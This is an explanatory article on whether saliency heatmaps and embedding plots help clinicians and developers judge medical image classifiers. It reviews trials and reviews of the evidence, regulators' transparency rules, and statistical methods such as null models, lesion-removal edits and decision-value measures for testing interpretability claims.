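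The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They first assessed two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%, then three with an ordinary model and three with a biased one. A randomly chosen half of the participants saw heatmaps with all six predictions.

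| Model | Heatmaps | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Ordinary | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have reduced accuracy slightly, had no effect, or improved it a fair amount. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no AI.

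This result counts against maps more than most of the earlier failures do, because here the map seems to have correctly marked what the model used, which was bone. In the wolf and husky experiment, most students mentioned the snow once they had seen the maps, but those students had taken machine learning courses, and the researchers had asked them how the algorithm worked. Jabbour's clinicians were diagnosing a patient, and two thirds of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Jabbour's own explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the map and what it shows about the model. Here, clinicians had to infer from a yellow patch on a vertebra that the model was estimating the patient's age.

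The trial was a survey with a handful of cases, so clinicians had no chance to learn how a particular model behaves over months of use. Training might help them, but *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found no study that followed clinicians for long enough to tell.

### Neurosurgeons, emergency physicians and dermatologists

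Their review covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical image classifiers. Most were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Attribution maps were by far the most common kind of explanation. Across all kinds of explanation, 34 studies explicitly measured clinicians' decisions, and 23 of them reported a benefit.

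That count overstates the benefit of the explanations. One of the 23 is a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The prediction added 5.2 percentage points, and the map added another 0.8, which was not statistically significant. Nearly a third of the decisions that people changed because of the explanation became worse. A study that compares doctors who have AI predictions and maps with doctors who have neither will usually overstate the maps' benefit, because it includes the benefit of the predictions.

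Other studies with a low risk of bias were no more encouraging. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed. In another, 45 emergency physicians treating real patients received predictions from an accurate model with Grad-CAM maps, but did not change their diagnoses. A significant improvement in diagnosis was reported in another deployment, across three centres, but Ud Din and colleagues don't separate the effect of the maps from that of the model.

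Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that they did, and both had changed how clinicians received the advice. One of these presented evidence for and against each diagnosis, so the reader had to compare them. The reviewers also mention a larger experiment, which they had to exclude because its designers made the explanations by hand. In that experiment, which covered 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical information. This suggests that maps would not protect users even if attribution algorithms stopped making mistakes.

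Specialists may still gain from maps in ways that these studies miss. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise ten photographs each, five of melanomas and five of harmless growths called seborrhoeic keratoses. A model first predicted clinical features such as "plaque" or "scale", then derived its diagnosis from those. It was right about seven of the ten. All 12 clinicians could see and alter the predicted features, and six also saw attribution maps.

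The six dermatologists with maps were right 81.7% of the time (49 of 60 diagnoses), compared with 75.0% (45 of 60) for the six without. The gap is only four answers, and one unusually good dermatologist could account for most of it. A one-tailed t-test, which tests only for improvement, gave p = 0.09, and a two-tailed test, which also tests for harm, would give about twice that. The result is equally compatible with a real benefit of several points and with no benefit, and a trial would need far more than 12 people to tell the two apart. The maps made no detectable difference to how often clinicians agreed with the model, so if the maps helped, it was not simply by making clinicians more compliant.

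### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Trials with clinicians are slow and expensive, so developers often instead measure how closely a map matches radiologists' outlines of the disease. Kayser and colleagues chose Grad-CAM partly because Saporta and colleagues (2022) had found that its maps matched such outlines better than those of the other common methods.

Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods on chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others drew a second set, to show how closely one expert's outlines match another's. The main score was intersection over union. If $A$ is the region the map marks and $B$ the radiologists' region,

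$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A perfect match scores 1. If a map marks 400 pixels that include the whole 100-pixel lesion, the score is 100/400, or 0.25. The hit rate is more lenient and depends only on whether the brightest point of the map falls inside the outline.

Grad-CAM performed best of the seven methods, but its overlap score was on average 24% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on findings that were small or complex in shape. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% below the radiologists'. But it matched the reference outlines better than the radiologists did for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). Overlap also tended to be better when the model was more confident, which is when a clinician least needs the map, although the correlation was weak.

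A developer can use these figures to judge whether a heatmap will point a reader to the right place, but not to determine what the classifier relied on. For example, the classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with a score of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the brightest point of the map landed on the device in only about 36% of cases. Either the classifier relied on the devices and Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place, or it relied on something that tends to accompany devices and Grad-CAM highlighted that correctly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that a poor match could be the fault of the model or of the method.

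A good match is also ambiguous, since the network may respond to something else in the same place, such as the sharpness of the image. A map that faithfully shows a shortcut also gets a lower score. Suppose a classifier detects collapsed lungs by recognising the drain that doctors have already inserted to treat them. A developer who picks the attribution method with the best overlap will hide that fault from the doctors who use the classifier.

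### Validated performance or visible reasons

Since attribution maps so seldom help clinicians catch errors, some researchers, including Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) and London (2019), conclude that trust in medical AI should rest first on validated performance. London compares AI with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, because trials and experience show what these drugs do for patients. An explanation of the mechanism is a poor substitute for such evidence, and plausible explanations have often been wrong. *To explain or not to explain?* adds that clinicians are said to care more about getting useful information from a trustworthy source than about how the source produced it. It also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder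 to recognise.

Validation can pass a model that is right for the wrong reasons. A test set from the same hospitals contains the same shortcuts, and the COVID-19 networks could use some of theirs even on X-rays from another country. Drug trials are less vulnerable to this problem because the chemistry of lithium is the same in every hospital, whereas a classifier's evidence may depend on the make of the scanner. This is a good reason not to trust a single accuracy figure, but it is a weaker objection to careful validation. If Jabbour's biased model had been tested with errors reported separately by age, the false cases of pneumonia among older patients would have been obvious without anyone having to interpret an attribution map. Such testing can still miss shortcuts that nobody thinks to test for.

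Rudin (2019) rejects the choice between an opaque model with validation and an opaque model with explanations. She wants models that are interpretable by design, which *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* describes as models whose structure is constrained so that people can inspect them directly. Her strongest argument is that an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. Because a wrong explanation in medicine may lead to the wrong treatment, she thinks it better to build a model that doesn't need a separate explanation.

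The dermatology model that Furby and colleagues used is close to what Rudin has in mind, since it bases its diagnosis on named clinical features that a doctor can read and correct. Seven of the 12 clinicians adjusted features, 93 times in all. Their changes generally improved the accuracy of the features but not of the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighed the features differently from the clinicians. Being able to see the steps of a decision did not make the steps medically sensible. In the model's favour, clinicians who adjusted features agreed with its original diagnosis on about 66% of those photographs, close to its real accuracy of 70%. Agreement was about 82% on photographs where nobody adjusted anything. But clinicians chose when to adjust features, and they may simply have done so on photographs where they already disagreed with the model.

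Jabbour's trial also bears on Rudin's proposal. If the biased model's maps were broadly faithful and clinicians followed it anyway, then guaranteeing faithfulness would not have been enough. A model that stated its evidence in words, such as "low bone density", might have done better than one that coloured the spine. Limited evidence supports this. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed one study in which ten radiologists found attribution maps of prostate scans hard to understand and clinically useless, and another in which seven clinicians who worked with named concepts on the same kind of scan reported better understanding and scored the scans more accurately. The two studies differed in design, but the clinicians in the second also judged concepts more clinically relevant than gradient-based maps.

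A third group defends explanations as a way to catch errors that validation misses. Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on Jabbour's trial, explains why in the University of Michigan article. If women with heart failure often go undiagnosed, a model trained on their records can learn that being female lowers the risk, and a test set with the same missing diagnoses will count its wrong predictions as correct. An explanation could reveal this problem, which the accuracy figure can't show. The horse tag and the X-ray side markers are good precedents for this argument.

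But the researchers who found those shortcuts had access to the model, thousands of images and time to edit them. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, participants spent about 40 seconds on an X-ray with a map, less than four seconds longer than on one without, which is too little extra time to audit a neural network. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* observes that people often use after-the-fact explanations to restore confidence in a model whose reliability is in doubt, and that these explanations may only add uncertainty. There is therefore a strong case for giving explanations to the team that tests a classifier before a hospital buys it, but a weak case for giving them to the doctor who uses it. A record of how often the classifier is right about patients like hers would give her a better basis for trust.

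### What regulators ask for

Ud Din and colleagues write that regulators increasingly demand explainability as a safety measure, but that there is no evidence that just any explanation makes a system safer. The main American and European texts are less specific than "demand" suggests. By 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible, so that clinicians could review the reasoning behind its output. In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles that define transparency more broadly, as clear information about a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, logic.

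The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. Makers of these devices must state how accurate the devices are, make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and design them so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on automatic advice. None of these requirements calls for an attribution map.

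The American request rests on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested almost the same assumption and found that it did not hold for attribution maps. The European concern about over-reliance could be tested differently, by giving clinicians some wrong advice and counting how often they accept it with and without the explanation. The written explanations in the chest X-ray study would have done badly on such a test, although the participants preferred them to everything else.

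## Turning a picture into a testable claim

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. A developer who shows a heatmap and says that it makes sense has not made a falsifiable claim. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, consider the lack of falsifiable claims the main obstacle to reliable research on how networks work. They argue that a vivid picture makes people feel they understand whether or not it is accurate, so researchers should be most sceptical of the pictures that seem most obvious.

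They ask for a hypothesis that could fail, a baseline for every picture, a numerical measure instead of a visual impression, and an experiment with people whenever a method is meant to inform people. Numbers matter partly because someone who inspects maps by eye can unintentionally pick out the ones that fit the hypothesis.

### From a very weak hypothesis to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis about feature-selective units, which respond mainly to one feature, such as curves.

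| Strength | Hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective units are the foundation of how the network functions. |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, the network will contain feature-selective units. |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, switching off selective units will lower test accuracy. |
| Strong | Switching off curve-selective units will lower accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the units are. If the network relies more on combinations of units, removing a curve-selective combination will lower accuracy further. |

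No result could contradict the first version, because "foundation" has no exact meaning. The second could fail, but finding such units would prove little, since they might exist by chance or have no effect on the output. The third specifies an experiment. The fourth also predicts on which images accuracy will fall and by how much, and it includes a rival explanation with a different prediction. If accuracy fell just as much on images of square objects, the strong hypothesis would be wrong, but the average one would still seem confirmed.

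Leavitt and Morcos write that the strong version separates what is necessary from what is sufficient, but both experiments remove activity, which tests only necessity. Removal can also exaggerate necessity, because the rest of the network learned to work with those units present. In an earlier study, the two researchers avoided this problem by penalising networks during training for having units that respond mainly to one class. The networks performed about as well without such units, and sometimes better.

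### Three levels of evaluation

A hypothesis about a picture may concern the network, the people who see the picture, or a decision they make with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation, which suit different claims:

- Application-grounded evaluation has real users perform the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest explanations written by people as a baseline.
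- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (forward simulation), or say what would have to change in the input to alter the output (counterfactual simulation).
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formal score, such as a deletion score, takes their place.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend formal scores mainly when experiments with people have already validated that kind of explanation, when the method is immature, or when human experiments would be unethical. Attribution maps often fail the first condition, since Colin and colleagues found no clear link between formal scores and how well people predicted a classifier's output. Even so, Sarpong and Commey report that most evaluations of attribution methods still use formal scores and that application-grounded evaluations are rare.

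Tasks within a level also differ in what they can establish. In the vote between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, participants chose between two explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe this kind of choice as a basic test of face validity, meaning whether an explanation looks right. Forward simulation is more demanding because a participant's answer can be wrong.

### A dead salmon and a random network

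In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 places show no real effect and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look significant.

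*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with BERT, a language model. The researchers replaced all its weights with random numbers, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged each layer's representations over the words of each sentence. They then tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the sentence's sentiment, positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and a simple classifier trained on the representations predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network had learned nothing.

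A correction for multiple tests would remove the false correlations, but comparing a network with guessing would still attribute to the network information that was already in the input. The paper demonstrates this harder problem with 1,000 sentences and a trained BERT. Simple classifiers trained on BERT's layers all beat guessing by a wide margin, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish any layer's result from those of 100 random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. In another test, on parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. Much of the information was already in the words and survived a pass through random layers.

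These experiments used text, but the remedy applies to image classifiers too. Researchers run the same analysis on $B$ null models, which resemble the real network but lack whatever the claim is about. If $T$ is the measured result for the real network and $T_b$ the result for null model $b$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If six of 100 null models do at least as well as the real network, the p-value is 7/101, or 0.069.

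The best null model depends on the claim. A fully randomised network tests whether training mattered, as in the 2018 checks of attribution maps. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block mattered, and a partly trained network tests whether the result appeared only late in training. Randomly rotating a layer's representations mixes the units but preserves all distances between images. This makes it a good control for claims about individual units but useless for claims about clusters, because rotation leaves the clusters intact.

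### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, like a poll result, and separates four kinds of failure:

- Estimation error means that the result changes with the random seed, the sample or the settings, or that nobody corrected for multiple tests. A t-SNE cluster that appears in only one run is an example.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. No map of regions can explain a classifier that recognises sepia photographs.
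- Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measure and claim occurs when, for example, a simple classifier can read a feature from a layer and someone concludes that the network uses that feature.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose a researcher tests each explanation by switching off every unit it leaves out. "Only A matters" passes, because A alone reproduces the output. "Only B matters" and "both matter" pass too. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since the first two are equally simple. The researcher can settle the question by setting the input to 0 and forcing each unit to 1 in turn. If only B mattered, forcing A to 1 would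 leave the output at 0, but the output becomes 1. Forcing B to 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way.

An image classifier can be redundant in the same way. If either a tumour or a hospital's marker is enough to produce the output "cancer", erasing the tumour from an image with both won't change the output, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use tumours. Pasting a tumour into a healthy image without a marker would change the output to "cancer", showing that it does.

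The paper asks researchers to report the following:

1. The behaviour and inputs they are explaining, the questions the explanation should answer, the form it may take, and their measure of its errors.
2. How large those errors are for the best explanation they found.
3. Whether other explanations fit equally well, in which case they should report the whole set.
4. How much the result varies with the seed, the data and the settings.
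5. How it compares with null models.
6. Whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or about a mechanism, and which alternatives remain open.

Sarpong and Commey propose a similar ten-item checklist for attribution studies. It covers details that a heatmap does not show, such as which output the map explains, whether the display drops the signs of the attributions, and which baseline the method used. Reporting these details makes a map reproducible, but a study could complete all ten items without stating what result would disprove its claim. One of their two example reports says only that an image classifier's map passed the randomisation check, without giving the similarity score needed to interpret the pass.

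### What an explanation can add to a decision

An explanation can meet all these standards and still be useless. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring how much an explanation improves a specified decision. In their example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, one that finds nothing scores 0, and not ordering one scores a fixed value in between, here 0.5.

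Suppose 40 of 100 patients have the disease. Someone who knows only this does best by ordering no biopsies, for an average score of 0.50. An ideal reader who could identify every sick patient from the scans would order biopsies for only those 40 and average 0.70. Guo and colleagues call the difference of 0.20 the theoretic value, the most anyone could gain from the scans.

Now suppose that real doctors see the scans and the model's predictions but no explanations, and order biopsies for 30 sick and 10 healthy patients. They score 0.60. Better use of the scans could add up to 0.10, which is the human-complementary value. If other doctors also see heatmaps and order biopsies for 34 sick and 8 healthy patients, they score 0.63. The behavioural value of the heatmaps is the gain of 0.03, less than a third of what was possible.

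Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the image and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. An algorithm computes the explanation from the image and the prediction, so it adds no information about the patient. Explanations can therefore help only people who fail to use all the information they already have. An easy first step is to measure how well people decide without explanations, because a heatmap can't help much if they are already close to the ideal.

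The answer depends on the scores. In the biopsy example, a missed disease counts the same as a healthy patient spared a biopsy, which few hospitals would accept. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a range of scores when the right ones are unclear.

They applied their method to two published experiments in which people classified texts with an AI's help. In the first, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, and without explanations they captured only about a fifth of the available value. Heatmaps over the words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. In the second, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people had not already used, and their effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. The method would have predicted these small effects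 before the experiment.

Highlighting words at random also raised accuracy on the hotel reviews, by 7 points. The 95% confidence intervals for real heatmaps (7 to 13 points) and random ones (3 to 10) overlap, so the information in the heatmaps may have added little. People may have followed the machine's predictions more often, as Lai and Tan found in the original study, which would help whenever the machine is more accurate than they are. Better decisions are therefore not evidence that an explanation is true, and studies that measure decisions also need a control such as random highlighting.

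### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that explanations should count as part of a model's evaluation. Two models can have the same accuracy while one relies on sound evidence and the other on a shortcut, and a good explanation would reveal the difference. It could help developers find the cause of a known failure, detect a bad reason behind a right answer, or predict a failure that nobody has seen yet. To do this, claims about how a model works must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The horse study met the last requirement when Lapuschkin and colleagues predicted that adding a source tag to a picture of a sports car would make the classifier label it a horse.

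Lee and colleagues find three common faults in causal methods, which many researchers would expect to meet these standards. These methods change something inside a network, for instance by switching off a unit, and record the effect. Lee and colleagues say they provide clearer hypotheses than heatmaps. However, the change often affects several behaviours at once, it has different effects on similar inputs, and changes to different features can have the same effect, so the experiment can't identify the real cause. In one case they cite, researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature linked to a language model's refusals, but the feature failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

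They rate four families of methods against the three standards, and none clearly meets all three. Heatmaps of a network's attention, the closest of the four to an attribution map, meet none of the standards. The ratings are overall judgements rather than measurements, and they don't directly cover attribution maps or embedding plots. But the three faults can also affect edited images, since erasing part of a photograph is an intervention too.

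### Testing whether a model uses the lesion

Suppose a developer presents mammograms with the tumours highlighted and says, "The map shows that the model uses the lesion." If this is true, altering the lesion should change the model's score more than altering similar tissue elsewhere. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, measures this in three networks that distinguish malignant from benign lesions. The method fills in the lesion, together with a 5 mm margin, from the surrounding tissue and records how far the malignancy score $s$ drops. It then subtracts the average drop for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast:

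$$\Delta = \big[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus L})\big] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R_k})\big]$$

Here $x^{\setminus L}$ is the image without the lesion and $x^{\setminus R_k}$ is the image without control region $k$. If the score is 2.0 for the intact image, 0.8 without the lesion and 1.8 on average without a control region, then $\Delta = 1.2 - 0.2 = 1.0$.

A full test of the developer's claim could run as follows:

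1. Choose the images before looking at any of their maps, for example all the cancers from 300 patients at a hospital that supplied no training data. Fix the map method, the editing method and the analysis too.
2. Calculate $\Delta$ for every image, and a confidence interval that allows for several images from the same patient.
3. Make the same edits and maps with randomised networks.
4. Compare $\Delta$ between images whose map marks the lesion and images whose map misses it.
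5. Decide in advance what would count as failure. If a drop below 0.5 is too small to matter, an interval entirely above 0.5 supports the claim that the model uses the lesion, an interval entirely below 0.5 refutes it, and any other interval leaves the question open.

The second step alone tests only the model, since an auditor could calculate $\Delta$ without making a heatmap. The map adds information only if it predicts the outcome of the edit, so $\Delta$ should be larger in images where the map marks the lesion than in images where it misses. There are probably enough misses for this comparison. In Jaheen's data, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or near the lesion in 58% of malignant images of less dense breasts and 44% of malignant images of dense breasts.

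Maps from randomised networks show how often a map would mark the lesion without training. A bright lesion might attract the map regardless of what the network had learned. Jaheen also used a control without a network, a filter that highlights small spots standing out from their surroundings. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a map with the best trivial alternative of this kind, because beating a random map is too easy.

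Choosing the analysis in advance matters as much as choosing the images in advance. Jaheen's main question was whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, after adjusting for differences such as the type of lesion. For maps made by blurring one small window at a time, the main analysis found that the lesion stood out 32% less from its background in dense breasts, a statistically significant gap. A reasonable alternative analysis, which adjusted separately for each map method, found a gap of about 15%, which was not significant, so a researcher who chose the analysis after seeing the results could have reported either one.

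### Checking the edits

The test assumes that the edit removes the lesion and changes nothing else important. Gurram (2026) checked part of this assumption in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, which studies models that answer written questions about medical images. After software erased lesions from the images, nine leading models still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions. These rates alone do not show that the models make little use of the image, because two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The edits may have left signs of disease behind, or the physicians may have been seeing something else. The evidence against the models is strongest for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings suggested that the erasure had worked and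 the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

A model can also respond to the traces of editing. Gurram therefore made control edits of the same shape with the same tool elsewhere in the image, and others in a ring around the lesion. The main measure is how much more often a model answers "absent" or refers the case to a doctor after the lesion is removed than after a control edit. A model that answers "absent" after every edit scores zero. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) adds a sham edit, which runs the same software on the same region but leaves the relevant feature in place. It also found that replacing a network's internal values for the area next to a feature had an intermediate effect, so using only distant control regions may make the boundary of the evidence look sharper than it is.

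How far a classifier's score falls when a region is removed depends on what replaces the region. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), blurring the regions that people had marked as evidence of a photograph's composition lowered the score by 1.02, compared with 0.16 for random control regions. Filling the marked regions with the image's average colour lowered it by 2.03, compared with 0.38 for the controls. The drop doubled, but with both edits it was five or six times as large as the drop for the controls. A prediction should therefore compare the marked regions with control regions, and ideally hold for two kinds of edit. In *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026), a medical model trained to depend on the relevant region passed such a test. It still responded when the region was removed with an editing tool not used in training, and it hardly responded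 to the same edit elsewhere.

The right editing tool depends on the classifier. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* studies networks that recognise AI-generated pictures. Filling a gap with a generative model would add the traces these networks detect, so the paper uses pixels from a matching source image instead.

### Testing whether a network separates the classes

"The plot shows that the network separates the classes" could mean that a simple classifier can use the network's representations to tell the classes apart, or that there are wide gaps between the classes. The developer has to choose a meaning before choosing a measure. To test the first, she can train a linear classifier on the representations and measure its accuracy. To test the second, she can calculate the silhouette score. In both cases she should use the original representations, not the plotted points.

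The test images must be new to both the network and the linear classifier. A network that has memorised shuffled labels, as in the 2018 label test, must separate nearly all its training images in its last layer, so a plot of them could show neat but meaningless clusters. Images of the same patient, or nearly identical photographs, should not appear in both the training and test sets.

Suppose the developer chooses the layer, the classes and 2,000 images from a new source in advance. She trains the linear classifier on half of the images and tests it on the other half, then does the same with 100 randomised networks. If accuracy is 91% with the trained network and between 62% and 74% with the random ones, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and training improved accuracy by at least 17 points. If the random networks reach 90%, the classes were easy to separate before training, and the plot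 is almost no evidence of what the network learned. She should state beforehand how large an improvement the claim requires, because with enough test images even a trivial improvement can be statistically significant.

If the network passes, the measurements support the claim and the plot only illustrates it.

### From a true claim to justified trust

A network that relies on the lesion, or separates the classes, is not necessarily reliable. The next test is whether the confirmed property predicts performance on new data. Jaheen's networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts and were also less accurate there, with scores of 0.755 and 0.820 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This fits the idea that relying on the lesion makes a classifier more dependable, but dense tissue also hides tumours, which could explain both differences. A better test would be to train many networks,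 measure how much each relies on the lesion, and check whether those that rely on it most lose the least accuracy at a new hospital.

The picture must also improve people's judgement. An experiment could randomly assign doctors to see the prediction alone, the prediction with its map, or the prediction with a placebo map from a randomised network. All the doctors would judge the same cases, including enough wrong predictions to measure how often doctors accept them. If the map raises acceptance of right predictions from 70% to 78% and of wrong ones from 70% to 76%, discernment, the gap between the two rates, has improved by only two points. If the placebo improves discernment at least as much, the claim that the map supports justified trust fails. To test whether the improvement is worth having, the experimenters can score the decisions as Guo and colleagues do.

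The people who use an embedding plot to judge a network are usually developers choosing or approving one. Experimenters could ask these developers to rank several networks by how accurate they will be on new data, which the experimenters already know. Half the developers would see the plots and the ordinary test accuracy, and the other half would see only the test accuracy. If the developers without plots rank the networks just as well, the plots give no additional reason for trust. Draganov and Dohn's informal quiz had no such comparison group.

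### Room for exploration

Researchers might object that requiring a hypothesis in advance would stifle discovery. Nobody could have written down a hypothesis about the source tag on the horse photographs before seeing it, so the requirement would have prevented that discovery. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work because the purpose of such work is to produce hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos likewise call intuition an indispensable first step and accept that one method may suggest a hypothesis that another tests.

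The practical solution is to look for patterns in one set of images and test them on another. Someone who looks through 40 groups of heatmaps, each with a 5% chance of looking suspicious by accident, should expect about two false leads. Testing the suspicious groups on fresh images, rather than on the images that suggested them, will expose most of these false leads.

Testing a picture often takes less work than the objection implies. Many null models need no retraining, and 20 of them are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. Trials with doctors are expensive, but they are needed only for claims that a picture helps doctors.

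Developers can still use an unconfirmed picture to look for duplicates and wrong labels, and to decide which photographs to open, which region to edit or which group of patients to examine separately. They should not offer it to a hospital, a regulator or a user as a reason to rely on the classifier.

Researchers may also include unconfirmed pictures in a paper as examples if they explain how they chose them. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* warns that a few maps can't show whether a method is informative or just favours certain parts of every image. From each group of patients, Jaheen chose the image whose Grad-CAM score was closest to the group's median. Several of the maps chosen this way could look unconvincing, but readers would know they are typical.
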